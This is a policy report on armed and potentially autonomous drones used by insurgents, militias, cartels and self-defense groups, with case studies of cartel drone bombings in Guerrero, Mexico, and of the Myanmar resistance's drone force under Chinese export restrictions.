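# Armed Drones and Robots in Private Hands: Self-Defense Groups, Militias, Cartels and the Rules That Could Limit Them

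## What counts as an autonomous armed robot, and which groups have armed drones

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon. Armed robots include these drones as well as armed machines that roll or walk. For decades, almost all armed drones belonged to states, because the aircraft cost millions and needed trained crews and satellite links. Cheap commercial drones gave other groups access. Since the mid-2010s, insurgents, criminal organizations and village defense forces have used small aircraft built for filming, farming or racing as weapons, and many of these groups say they do so in self-defense. People still steer almost all of the machines. But software that can follow or pick out a target is getting cheaper, as are four-legged and humanlike robots, and it is not obvious what could keep armed machines that make their own decisions out of private hands.

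### From remote control to machines that pick their own targets

What separates one armed machine from another is how much a person decides, and how late.

With a remotely piloted drone, a person makes every decision, from choosing the target to steering the drone into it. A common type is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small, fast aircraft that a pilot flies using the view from its camera and that often explodes on impact. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a Reuters report, describes how separatists and jihadists in Mali used FPV drones to attack the army and its Russian allies in April 2026. Jamming, which drowns out the radio link, can make the pilot lose control of the drone in the last seconds before impact.

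Terminal guidance steers a drone in the last seconds of its flight. The pilot still chooses what to attack, for example by marking a truck on the screen. Software then keeps the drone aimed at the truck for the rest of the flight, even if the pilot loses the link.

An autonomous armed robot is a machine carrying a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack a target without a further human decision. For example, someone might send it toward a road, where its software looks for anything resembling a military truck and attacks a match that no person has seen. One state-owned example is Russia's V2U attack drone. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) labels it "autonomous terminal selection" and puts the time from cue to fire at about five seconds. The institute, a think tank in Sydney, compiled its timings from military statements, interviews and press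 reports, so the figure is better read as an order of magnitude.

A drone can fly without a pilot and still not be autonomous in this sense, because a person may have picked its destination before take-off. The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) includes an unnamed government's description of drones that armed groups began to fly in 2018 over distances of more than 50 kilometres, without depending on radio control or satellite navigation. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism wrote the report with Conflict Armament Research, an organization that traces weapons recovered in war zones. The word "swarm" causes similar confusion. The Institute for Economics & Peace defines a swarm as a group of drones that share data, divide up tasks and select their own targets, so ten drones flown by ten pilots would not count.

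Press reports can also blur the line between piloted and autonomous drones. Corey-Boulet and colleagues open with a quadcopter that "locks on" to a vehicle in Mali. The phrase could equally describe a skilled pilot's dive or terminal guidance, and footage of the dive alone rarely shows which it was. When the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism consulted governments in 2022 and 2023, none reported artificial intelligence in the armed drones of non-state groups. A 2023 survey that the office cites found 24 military attack drones whose makers advertised automated or autonomous features, none of them commercially available. Both findings are now more than three years old, and this kind of software changes quickly.

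### Insurgents, militias, cartels and everyone else

United Nations disarmament standards define an armed group as one that can use arms for political, ideological or economic ends, is outside the formal military, and is not under the control of the state in which it operates.

Insurgents fight to overthrow a government or to break away from it. In Mali, JNIM, al-Qaeda's regional affiliate, is the first kind, and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist force, is the second. Militias fight for a community, a faction or a patron, often alongside the state, though some later fall out with it, as the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces did with Sudan's army. Cartels use violence to protect a business. Self-defense groups consist of residents who say they are protecting their own community. A group can gradually change type while keeping its drones, as when a village patrol begins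 to tax the road it guards.

Whether an armed security company falls within the subject of this report depends on who hires it. In Haiti, a private contractor has flown armed drones against gangs on the government's behalf. The pilots may be private employees, but their authority to use force comes from a state, which can be asked to answer for it, so this case is at the edge of the subject. A company doing the same for a mine owner or landowner, without a state mandate, would fall within it.

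Foreign sponsorship does not move a group across that boundary. An FLA spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians trained the separatists' drone pilots in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the region. Even if the spokesman is right, the FLA does not answer to the government of Mali.

Individuals have also used drones in this way. In 2015 a Japanese environmental protester landed a drone carrying radioactive sand on the roof of the prime minister's office. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism lists the case among attacks by armed groups, though a lone protester is not really an armed group. Rules aimed at organizations can miss an individual with a hobby drone.

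### Three meanings of "self-defense"

In criminal law, self-defense is an individual right. A person commits no crime by using necessary and proportionate force against an unlawful attack that is under way or about to begin. Most legal systems also allow force to protect other people. The details vary by country, but courts normally look at what one person did, the danger they were responding to, and when they acted.

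A community that says it is defending itself is usually making a political claim that the police and army have abandoned or are attacking its residents, who have armed themselves in response. The claim can be sincere and accurate, but it has no fixed legal meaning. Each country's law determines whether residents may form an armed patrol and which weapons they may use.

A state's right of self-defense comes from international law. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a member state's right to use force, alone or with allies, if it suffers an armed attack. The state must report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

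Suppose a cartel attacks a village and the residents form a group and buy drones. A resident who fires at gunmen breaking into the house may well have a good defense in court, but belonging to the group doesn't strengthen it. Drones are especially useful for attacking distant targets, but a strike on a camp several kilometres away, on a night when nobody from the camp is attacking, will usually fail the test of an imminent threat, however dangerous the people in the camp are. The residents can't rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, because a village is not a state. If the fighting amounts to an armed conflict, the laws of war, including the ban on attacking civilians, bind the residents' group as they bind the army, and the government can still prosecute the group's members simply for taking up arms.

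A serious objection is that it seems perverse to hold villagers to a state's criminal code when the state itself is the attacker, as Myanmar's resistance says of the military government. International law addresses this only slightly. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions treats wars by peoples against colonial domination, foreign occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts, which gives their fighters more protection, but few of today's drone-flying groups fit that description. A group can have a strong moral case and a weak legal one, and a seller or customs officer can learn very little about either from the words "self-defense". A government can change residents' legal position by enrolling them in an auxiliary police force, but their authority then comes from the government, which becomes responsible for how they use it.

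### How far armed drones have spread

The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism divides a group's path to a drone attack into three stages. Acquisition is any way the group obtains drones, parts or technology. Weaponization is altering a drone the group already has to increase its capacity to attack. Deployment covers the aims and targets for which the group uses the drone.

Twenty-one governments answered the office's questionnaire by February 2023. They volunteered, and nobody checked their answers, so the results describe only those 21. Fourteen reported that armed groups bought or tried to buy drones commercially, 11 reported smuggling, ten reported illicit manufacture or modification and eight reported supply by another state. The average was 2.6 routes per country, which suggests that closing one would not be enough. Eleven governments had seen some form of weaponization, but the office counts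 even an added camera as weaponization. The most common use was surveillance, and only six governments had seen attempted or actual use of explosives.

Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, found non-state groups with drones in at least nine African countries and argued that most begin by scouting and filming, then move on to attacks. Islamic State's branch in West Africa was using drones to watch its targets by 2020 and carried out its first armed drone attack in December 2024. Al-Shabaab in Somalia used them to film and coordinate an assault in 2020 but had not attacked with one as of late 2025.

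Counts of the groups that have reached the last stage vary by source. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), from ACLED, a monitoring organization that logs individual events of political violence, gives 469 non-state groups that used drones in an attack at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The Institute for Economics & Peace counts 565 armed groups between 2018 and 2025, a period in which recorded drone strikes of all kinds rose 115-fold. Yet the same institute's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*, published by Vision of Humanity, has the number of non-state groups rising from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023. New adopters alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Most likely, the 91 covers a single year, while the larger totals include every group that used drones in an attack at any point over several years.

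Totals like these also count a village unit with one quadcopter the same as the Rapid Support Forces, one of the two sides in Sudan's war. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in that war in 2025, according to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Since ACLED found non-state drone use in at least 17 countries that year, the hundreds of groups are probably concentrated in a few wars. Myanmar, with its many local resistance units, presumably accounts for many of them.

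Attack counts are more informative. In its first recorded drone attack in West Africa, in September 2023, JNIM dropped two explosives that failed to go off. By mid-November 2026, ACLED had logged 187 attacks by the group, according to Corey-Boulet and colleagues, and 235 across four countries including those by the FLA and its predecessors. Islamic State's West African branch had 15. Some of the apparent growth comes from better counting. Thirteen months earlier, Dass had credited JNIM with "at least 17" attacks, and the other 170 are unlikely to have all happened in that time.

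Counts of drone attacks can vary widely even for the same country and year. For Colombia in 2025, The Guardian reported 149 attacks by ACLED's count and 333 by the defense ministry's. Both counts rose steeply from 2024, when they were 38 and 61. They differ partly because ACLED counts events, which can differ from the number of individual strikes, and classifies a drone strike during a gun battle as part of the battle. For Mexico, Small Wars Journal (2026) cites an American research center's estimate of 221 weaponized drone incidents by criminal groups from 2021 to 2025, with 77 people killed.

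Non-state groups' use of armed drones took shape in the Middle East. Islamic State began using drones for scouting and propaganda in 2014 and for attacks by 2016, and Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, traces later programs in Syria, Yemen and Africa to its example. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) state in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* that more than 90 percent of non-state drone attacks occur in the Middle East and North Africa. That figure fits poorly with Horsey's description, in the same piece, of Myanmar as the world's most active drone theater after Ukraine, and the West African and Colombian numbers make it look doubtful for 2026.

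Armed groups share skills as well as machines, and customs forms don't cover skills. Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to the Lake Chad basin in late 2024, and Dass describes help passing even between groups with opposed ideologies, such as the Houthis and al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

### Where a limit can act

Efforts to keep armed machines out of private hands can target four things: their sale, the movement of parts across borders, the software and connections the machines depend on, and their use.

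The obvious controls at the point of sale are checks on buyers and records of who bought what. Conflict Armament Research documented 28 quadcopters that Iraqi forces had recovered from Islamic State between 2016 and 2019, and traced seven of them to distributors. It traced two others to a company that sold to retail customers for cash and kept no record of names or serial numbers, so it could trace them no further. Ten of the 21 governments in the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's survey said they require retailers to keep records by serial number.

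Border checks give officials another chance to intercept drones and their parts. In May 2021 Philippine authorities stopped 900 kilograms of small motors because the model was more capable than the declared civilian purpose required. But these shipments can be hard to recognize. The manufacturer of the two untraceable quadcopters had described its shipments to the retailer as "digital cameras", and one government told the UN researchers of an attack drone that contained no part made for a drone. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that no binding international agreement deals specifically with armed drones and that existing export-control arrangements cover only parts of the problem.

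Companies can keep some control over machines they have already sold through software and connections. A maker can program a geofence, a boundary that warns the user or stops the drone from flying in a given area, and a satellite company can cut off a customer. These controls become less effective as machines rely less on outside connections. The FLA already controls some drones through fiber-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, and a robot that selects its own targets may need no link after launch.

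That leaves use, which police, courts, armies and the laws of war address mostly after the harm is done. They work best when a drone has a pilot, because a court can ask that person why they chose the target. With an autonomous armed robot, the last human decision may be to switch it on, made hours before the attack by someone who never saw who was there.

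## Mexican villages and cartels: drones on both sides

In parts of Guerrero, a mountainous state on Mexico's Pacific coast, villagers and cartel gunmen watch each other with commercial drones, and the cartels also use theirs to drop explosives. Human pilots control the drones on both sides. The villagers' claim to self-defense is about as strong as such claims get, because they warned the authorities for weeks before the worst attack. Mexico has already tried to turn similar groups into a police force in neighboring Michoacán.

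### A village force and its equipment

Guajes de Ayala is a cluster of seven farming communities on a mountain drug-trafficking route to the port of Acapulco. Its members hold the land collectively, as an *ejido*. Janetsky (2026), in the March Associated Press report *Civilians that were under siege by a Mexican cartel fight back*, traces the local self-defense group to 2020, when the cartel La Nueva Familia Michoacana tried to take over the area. Residents said the cartel logged their land illegally and tried to make them fight its rivals. They armed themselves, and sporadic gunfights went on for nearly a year. Most families fled, and the population fell from 1,600 to 400.

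The group rearmed in October 2025. Its leader, Javier Hernández, said the cartel had begun pushing into the area again, setting up fentanyl labs and monitoring the villages by drone. When Janetsky visited, about 50 men were patrolling with AK-47 and AR-15 rifles and watching about 100 gunmen camped a few miles away. They also had drone detectors, access to the cartel's radio frequencies, and DJI drones worth thousands of dollars. DJI, a Chinese manufacturer, has built flight limits into many of its products.

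The villagers use the DJI drones for surveillance. Janetsky describes no armed drones in the group's hands, and no autonomous ones.

Surveillance still has military value. Quadratín Guerrero's *Detectan en Guajes de Ayala base de operaciones de la Familia Michoacana* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the community announced it had used drone flights to find the exact locations of cartel bases and had given the coordinates to the authorities. Either an army patrol or 50 men with rifles could use those coordinates. Dass finds that African armed groups usually use drones for scouting before they use them to attack. Guajes de Ayala could do the same, but no report shows that it has moved to attacks.

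### Six months of attacks and warnings

The cartel began attacking the villages with explosive drones on June 15, 2026, and used heavy machinery to cut a road. Hernández said he had sent evidence to the phone of a colonel in an infantry battalion based in Ciudad Altamirano, but no help had come. He said old people and children could not get to safety from the bombs, though other adults could hide (Navarrete Lezama, *Se arman ejidatarios contra crimen en Guerrero*, 2026). By late June, residents of the Guerrero highlands had kept watch around the clock for 15 days and were circulating a map of the routes they believed gunmen were using. El Imparcial's *Habitantes de la sierra de Guerrero cumplen 15 días de vigilancia permanente* (2026) reports that residents said the authorities still had not answered.

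At six in the morning on July 8, drones began bombing Guajes de Ayala while gunmen fought the self-defense group on the ground. Marilu Solorio, 24, was hiding in an abandoned clinic with 70 other women, children and elderly people, according to an Associated Press interview with her in ABC News' *Mexican village that warned of cartel offensive during World Cup* (2026). The clinic had been abandoned because public services had collapsed, as El Imparcial's *Escuelas cerradas y clínicas en el olvido* (2026) described in June. Women sheltering there asked the authorities to send help by air because gunmen had surrounded them, according to Unomásuno's *Reportan ataques armados y con drones* (2026).

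Mexican authorities quickly denied the attack, although residents had livestreamed gunfire and smoke. Within two days, state police and soldiers were patrolling in Guerrero on foot, in vehicles and from the air, according to RT en Español's *Despliegan en México un operativo por tierra y aire* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, so its account needs some caution, but such a deployment is hard to reconcile with the denial. Security analyst David Saucedo plausibly attributed the slow response to the World Cup, telling the Associated Press that Mexico had sent 100,000 security personnel mainly to the three cities hosting matches and had taken many of them from other states.

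Trouble continued after the deployment. In the November statement, the community also reported that a resident abducted on November 4 was still missing and that threats had driven a whole family to sell its cattle and leave. The community warned that residents would organize to defend themselves if the authorities did nothing. They had already been doing so for six years, so the warning was probably meant to pressure the government.

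On Sunday, November 29, drones bombed another highland community while a Catholic priest was visiting. The priest had been helping members of El Balcón, an ejido where the same cartel had kidnapped eight people in September, according to *Drone-bombing the biosphere* (Deslandes, 2026). Seven are home, and one is still missing. El Balcón's members also reported a drone attack on El Rinconcito, a hamlet of about five families (Quadratín Guerrero, 2026, *Bombardean con drones pueblo de la Sierra de Ajuchitlán, denuncian*). Residents told Gutierrez that La Nueva Familia Michoacana was responsible (2026, *La Nueva Familia Michoacana es señalada por ataques con bombas*).

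Other cartels in Guerrero use the same method. Janetsky (2026) reported in *Mexican cartel armed with explosives launched from drones attacks rural communities* that drone attacks by Los Ardillos, a fairly small local group, forced 800 to 1,000 families to flee in May. Families had begun to return by August, according to Jimenez (2026) in *Families Displaced by the Ardillos Return Home in Guerrero, Mexico*.

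### Have self-defense groups attacked with drones?

There is little evidence that other Mexican self-defense groups have used armed drones. In the best-documented episode, self-defense fighters in the Michoacán town of Tepalcatepec found two drones carrying explosives in July 2020, according to *Mexican Cartel Tactical Note #46* (Bunker, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020). The Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG), one of Mexico's most powerful, had allegedly tried and failed to use them against a rival coalition called Cárteles Unidos.

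That coalition is the closest thing to a self-defense movement with armed drones. Mexico's Defense Ministry lists it among the main criminal users of drones, according to Latin Times, and its members include former self-defense groups. Some of its factions have posed as self-defense groups to justify their checkpoints and weapons, according to a 2021 news report quoted in Small Wars Journal.

Groups that once defended villages, or say they do, have probably bombed people from drones. There seems to be no clear public case of an independent village force doing so. Some may have, since a village that had bombed a cartel camp would have good reasons to keep quiet, and no one has confirmed who carried out most drone attacks in Mexico.

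### What the attack counts cover

The figure of 221 weaponized drone incidents between 2021 and 2025 comes from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) uses publicly available information from ACLED's event records. All 77 deaths occurred in 27 of the incidents, about one in eight.

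The researchers could not identify the group behind 136 of the incidents, or 62 percent. They linked 42 to CJNG and 28 to La Nueva Familia Michoacana. CJNG may well be the heaviest user, but the ranking is weak because so many incidents are unattributed, and it may partly reflect which groups film their attacks or fight near reporters. La Nueva Familia Michoacana had six recorded incidents in 2023, 20 in 2024, of which 15 took place in three days in March, and two in 2025. The low 2025 figure was a poor guide to what the cartel would do in Guerrero the following summer.

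Drone attacks most often target civilians, community defense forces and rival groups, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of the report. Attacks on police and soldiers are less frequent but seem to be rising. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026) describes a separate study of 44 incidents from 2017 to 2024, in which Håvard Haugstvedt compared the cartels' method to small-scale strategic bombing.

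Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* (2026) describes how CJNG bombed rural areas of Michoacán where Cárteles Unidos had local support, driving out tens of thousands of people. That helps explain why only one incident in eight kills anyone. If the aim is to empty a village, the bombing succeeds once the families leave, and a death count leaves out most of the harm.

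The Mexican military's numbers are much higher. The Alabama Gazette's *Mexican Drug Cartels Weaponize Drones in Escalating Conflict* (2025) attributes a count of 260 drone bombings in 2023 alone to the army, more than NCITE found in five years. *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions*, from the weapons consultancy ARES, gives the same number.

Differences in sources and in the unit of counting probably explain most of the gap. ACLED relies largely on public reports, and journalists in cartel territory often censor themselves, so an attack on five families in the mountains may never enter its records. The army also receives reports from its own patrols. As in Colombia, ACLED counts events, while the army may be counting each strike or even each bomb, which can produce a much higher total. For the three days in March 2024, NCITE lists 15 incidents, in which the cartel dropped more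 than 20 explosives according to the report's summary, or more than 40 according to Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026), an account of a webinar by the same researchers. Without the army's counting rules, nobody can say how much of the gap each difference explains.

NCITE's figure is probably a minimum. In April 2025 Mexican authorities seized 2,889 drone munitions in one operation in Sinaloa, according to ARES, or 13 for every incident NCITE counted. The records also start late. Reports based on ACLED data date Mexican criminal groups' first armed drones to 2021, a year after the discovery in Tepalcatepec, while ARES dates the first use to 2017 or earlier.

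ACLED had logged at least 54 drone strikes by Mexican armed groups in 2026 by late August, close to the previous year's pace. Colombia has overtaken Mexico in the number of such strikes, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in ACLED's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026). Within Mexico, the attacks have spread well beyond Michoacán and Guerrero. Zarate (2026) reports in *Cárteles mexicanos usan drones para lanzar explosivos y transportar drogas* that 17 of the country's 32 states are affected.

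### From dropped explosives to drones that crash into targets

Most cartel attacks still use a small commercial drone that drops an explosive and flies back. CJNG has also used FPV drones that explode on contact, and has experimented with controlling drones by fiber-optic cable. Brookings points out that investigators cannot track a drone back to its pilot if it never returns.

Cartels other than CJNG also have armed drones. In October 2025, state police in Tamaulipas, on the Texas border, seized impact drones and counter-drone systems from a Gulf Cartel faction (Bunker 2026, *Los Metros Faction of the Cártel del Golfo (CDG) Arsenal of Explosives*). The same month, three drones carrying explosives hit a state prosecutor's office in Baja California and damaged vehicles, according to the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2026). In April 2021, Mexico's defense secretary had already acknowledged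 drone attacks on police, but the army did not admit until August 2024 that cartel drones had killed soldiers.

The CJNG cartel has dedicated drone operators, and raids have uncovered its workshops for modifying drones. *The Drones of CJNG* (Vilter, McCoid and colleagues, 2026) found that the cartel also uses drones to watch Mexican and American security forces and to carry drugs. According to GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026), cartel members learn from the war in Ukraine through online footage and tactical discussions, and some may have sought combat experience there. The evidence for online learning is much stronger than the evidence that cartel members have gone to the front.

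None of these accounts describes a cartel drone with terminal guidance, let alone one that selects its own targets. NCITE's researchers expect autonomy to strengthen the cartels, though its main attraction may be saving labor rather than improving aim. Frightening families out of a valley doesn't require software that can tell one truck from another. But a cartel has to recruit and pay pilots and lookouts, who may talk if the police catch them. Brookings predicts that remote and automated systems will let criminal groups hold territory with far fewer people. If that's right, cartels could start buying autonomy well before they need it for accuracy.

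### The case for arming the villages

Jesús Domínguez, one of the men on patrol in Guajes de Ayala, told Janetsky that "you need to respond with force" or the cartel will overwhelm you. The events of 2026 support him. The community reported the threat, named the attackers and sent evidence to an officer, but was still bombed. The attackers had about twice as many men, and their drones could strike from beyond rifle range. Other villages have reached the same conclusion as Domínguez. UNAM's *Guerrero*, a news summary from Mexico's national university, describes 800 farmers from 43 communities taking up arms against the cartel while Andrés Manuel López Obrador was president, around the time that drones dropped four homemade bombs near one of their villages.

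In February 2013, a couple of hundred armed men in Michoacán declared they would drive out the Knights Templar, a cartel that ran most of the state and extorted money from nearly every business in it. Their movement grew to about 15,000 men in 34 municipalities and dismantled the cartel within two years, according to *Ten Years of Vigilantes* (Le Cour Grandmaison, 2023), which followed the movement for a decade through fieldwork and more than 70 interviews.

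The same study contains the best evidence against the villagers' case. Drug traffickers who wanted the Knights Templar gone joined the movement from the start, some of them as leaders, and brought weapons and inside knowledge. Several of Le Cour Grandmaison's sources said that CJNG's founder, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, supported the movement in 2013 to help his group regain a foothold in the state. After the victory, local commanders kept their men, their checkpoints and their influence over politics and trade. Some of their groups later joined Cárteles Unidos and fought CJNG, which had reportedly backed the movement, from 2019 to 2022. An activist told Le Cour Grandmaison that the autodefensas left fragmentation behind. The peace that the movement promised did not last, and homicides in Michoacán rose by 187 percent between 2015 and 2021. The study can't show how many of those deaths trace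 back to the self-defense groups, since cartels elsewhere were splitting and fighting too.

Janetsky finds the same pattern across the country. Where criminal groups are more present than the police, she writes, cartels have co-opted or massacred nearly every self-defense movement in recent history. In Michoacán, however, Indigenous community police were still active in and around Cherán and Ostula in 2023, and two other self-defense groups survived with money from avocado and banana growers. Those groups had the support of an established community institution or a legal source of income. Guajes de Ayala has its ejido, but no export industry to pay for its patrols.

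The self-defense group already depends on criminals. Mexico's gun laws are strict and cartels smuggle in most of the country's weapons, so a village that wants rifles has few other sources. One gunman confirmed that the group buys from cartels but did not say which. Another said that he used to belong to CJNG and had received money to join. Two local gangs that are fighting La Nueva Familia Michoacana let residents cross their territory, which keeps the villages from being cut off. Hernández insists that the group is independent and says he has refused alliances with self-defense groups that prey on civilians. He may be telling the truth, but a gang that controls the road out can demand something in return later. Domínguez told Janetsky that groups like this one lose their independence when people join criminals just to survive.

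### When the state made vigilantes into police

Legalization could in theory reduce that dependence, because the state would supply the weapons and wages and could hold the men to its rules. Mexico tried it in Michoacán in 2014. A federal commissioner, Alfredo Castillo, negotiated an agreement for groups to submit lists of their members for vetting and hand over or register their heavy weapons by May 10. On that day more than 400 men became the Fuerza Rural, a new rural police force, and one of the movement's founders told the cameras, "We are the government now!" The men received uniforms, weapons, vehicles and the promise of a salary.

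A member who enrolled said the state handed out uniforms and a few guns, but local bosses still paid him. The government got a register of armed men with their addresses. It also enforced the new rules selectively. Groups that cooperated seemed free to keep illegal weapons, while José Manuel Mireles, a popular leader who had rejected the deal, spent more than three years in prison without trial for possessing unregistered ones. The vetting was supposed to keep cartel members out, but traffickers were already among the movement's leaders, and the government needed their cooperation.

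Le Cour Grandmaison argues that the spread of armed groups does not mean that the state has withdrawn, which contradicts the villagers' main premise. Since 2006 an average of more than 4,000 troops have been permanently stationed in Michoacán, and officials have bargained with whichever local strongmen could keep order. Guerrero looks similar in some respects. An army battalion is within reach of Guajes de Ayala, Hernández passes intelligence to law enforcement, and a Marine captain told Janetsky that his forces do answer calls for help from rural areas. Whether the state is absent or merely fails to come makes a large difference for policy, though it may not matter to the people being bombed. A government that has soldiers nearby can be pressed to send them, and arming the village makes it easier for that government to stay away.

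Community police elsewhere in Guerrero have asked for that kind of help. In August, members of two Indigenous organizations under attack by Los Ardillos called on the government to stop the violence, investigate a mayor's alleged ties to organized crime and release their leader, whom it had detained (de Dios Palma, 2026, *Urgen desplazados a combatir a Los Ardillos*). The detention fits Janetsky's observation that Mexico has never decided whether to negotiate with such groups or prosecute them.

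On this record, the villagers have a good case for lookouts, surveillance drones and detectors, and a defensible one for rifles while gunmen are closing in. Their case for armed drones would be weaker. The best argument for them is that bombing a camp might deter the next attack or kill the crew that would launch it, but it would not stop a drone already in the air. The explosives would probably have to come from a cartel, like the rifles. If a cartel later absorbed the group, it would also get the drones and trained pilots. Tepalcatepec, where the Michoacán uprising began and the Fuerza Rural received its uniforms, was by 2020 a battleground between CJNG and a coalition that included former self-defense groups. If a shop had sold drones to the town's defenders in 2013, it could not have known which side would be flying them seven years later.

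## Myanmar's resistance: a drone force and the squeeze on its supplies

The groups fighting Myanmar's military government had no armed drones when they formed in 2021. Within three years they were using them on a scale that few non-state forces have matched. In late 2024 China, the source of most of the drones, restricted exports at the military's request. A common farm drone now costs twice what it did in 2023, and the groups' monthly drone strikes fell by more than two thirds between January 2024 and February 2025. The strikes had begun to fall before China acted, so the restrictions explain at most part of the decline. The restrictions also affected only the resistance, while the military, which had overthrown an elected government, could still buy from states.

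### An air force built from farm drones

On February 1, 2021, the military seized power from the government of Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party had won an election three months earlier. Soldiers killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Young people from cities and villages then formed new armed units, many called People's Defense Forces. Some answer to the National Unity Government (NUG), a shadow government set up by ousted lawmakers and their allies. Many fight alongside ethnic armies that had already been at war with the state for decades.

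The new resistance units faced an army of about 350,000 with jets, helicopters and no rival in the air. They had few rifles and little ammunition, but could buy Chinese farm drones, which some people already knew how to fly, and small camera drones (Arnold, 2026, *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight*). The first report of a resistance drone attack came in December 2021 from Pale, a township in the central Sagaing region, according to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), which draws on the monitor's event data and 17 interviews. Early targets were convoys, checkpoints and camps. Groups later built their own drones.

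*The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attributes the rapid spread of drones among such groups to commercial components, open-source knowledge, decentralized networks for sharing it, and improvised production. Customs officers can stop components but can do little about the other three. In Myanmar, a group called Shar Htoo Waw trains other units, and fighters have studied online tutorials and footage from Ukraine. The Diplomat (2025) reports that experts abroad gave technical help and Burmese emigrants sent money, and that videos of successful strikes encouraged the emigrants to give more. Drone skills also helped the new, poorly armed units win the cooperation of the older ethnic armies, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*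 (2025). A 27-year-old IT engineer leads one drone unit of about 60 members in Karenni state, on the Thai border.

"We don't have the fighter jet, we don't have the helicopter," one fighter said in an interview that Arnold cites, explaining why his side relies on drones for its airstrikes. The NUG's deputy home minister, Kyaw Ni, said in November 2026 that his government takes up arms to protect the people (Radio Free Asia, 2026). Myanmar's military carried out 1,134 airstrikes in the first five months of 2025, up from 197 in the same months of 2023, by ACLED's count.

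Small drones do little against a jet already overhead. The resistance has mostly used them to attack the military on the ground, and at least twice to try to kill senior generals. This is self-defense in the political sense, because a population is resisting a government that bombs it, but the resistance is fighting an offensive war. The villagers of Guajes de Ayala have a much narrower claim to self-defense, since they fly drones to see who is coming.

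The largest use of drones came in Operation 1027, an offensive that three ethnic armies launched in northern Shan state in October 2023. They and their allies are thought to have dropped about 20,000 bombs from drones, mostly agricultural models, on fortified positions they could not have taken with rifles. By the end of 2024 the resistance held more than 40 percent of the country. Arnold writes that drones were essential to these gains, but also credits the military's exhaustion, good coordination between the three groups, and the artillery they captured as they advanced.

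### What counts as a strike

By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups in over 600 places. It counts all strikes on one place in one day as a single event and, as in its Colombian figures, treats strikes during a gun battle as part of the battle.

This rule leaves more than a third of Myanmar's drone events out of the strike counts. *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* (Su Mon Thant, 2026) reports 4,704 events involving drones on all sides from 2021 to October 2025, of which 3,016 were separate strikes and 1,688 took place in battles. The omitted events probably include much of Operation 1027. If a group switched from raiding checkpoints to besieging towns, its recorded strikes could fall even as it flew more drones.

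### The squeeze

Myanmar's military asked China to block drone parts and other dual-use goods during a deputy minister's visit in September 2024, according to ACLED. Radio Free Asia reports that the deputy home minister made a similar appeal at a security conference in China in September 2023. Either there were two appeals or one source has the wrong year. The clampdown began in November 2024, according to Arnold. China also closed some border crossings, which pushed buyers onto longer and more expensive routes, and the military reportedly ordered the arrest of people who imported or sold such goods inside Myanmar.

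An expert interviewed by ACLED said a farm drone of the kind used in combat cost about $3,000 in 2023 and about $6,250 by the spring of 2025. Su Mon Thant, who wrote the ACLED report, later said the cost of a self-built drone had risen from $500 to $6,000 and that groups could no longer even buy batteries. Her figures are hard to reconcile with the Karenni commander's remark to DW in July 2025 that a drone built to crash into its target can cost a few hundred dollars, but Su Mon Thant may have been comparing different machines. The expert's estimate that the price roughly doubled is safer to use, though it comes from only one person.

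The strike counts changed even more than the price. In January 2024, ACLED recorded more than 130 drone strike events by the resistance and five or six by the military. In February 2025, it recorded fewer than 40 by the resistance and nearly 50 by the military, which was ahead for the first time.

### How much of the fall came from supply

Resistance strikes began falling in early 2024, at least eight months before the request that ACLED describes and ten months before the clampdown. China's restrictions therefore can't have started the decline, though they may have deepened it or prevented a recovery.

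Starting from January 2024 also makes the decline look larger, because drone use was unusually high during the first phase of Operation 1027, which had just ended. Progressive Voice's *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar* (2026), also based on ACLED data, finds that armed clashes rose steadily from 2021 to 2024. The groups may therefore have been either flying less or using a larger share of their drones in battles, where the strike count misses them. A monthly count of drone use in battles by each side would help show which.

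Jamming fits the timing somewhat better. After its defeats in Shan state, the military bought Russian and Chinese jammers in bulk, and by 2025 it had them at almost all its major bases and with troops in the field. One small group in Sagaing told ACLED it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jammers. Other groups kept flying drones but saved them for safer conditions.

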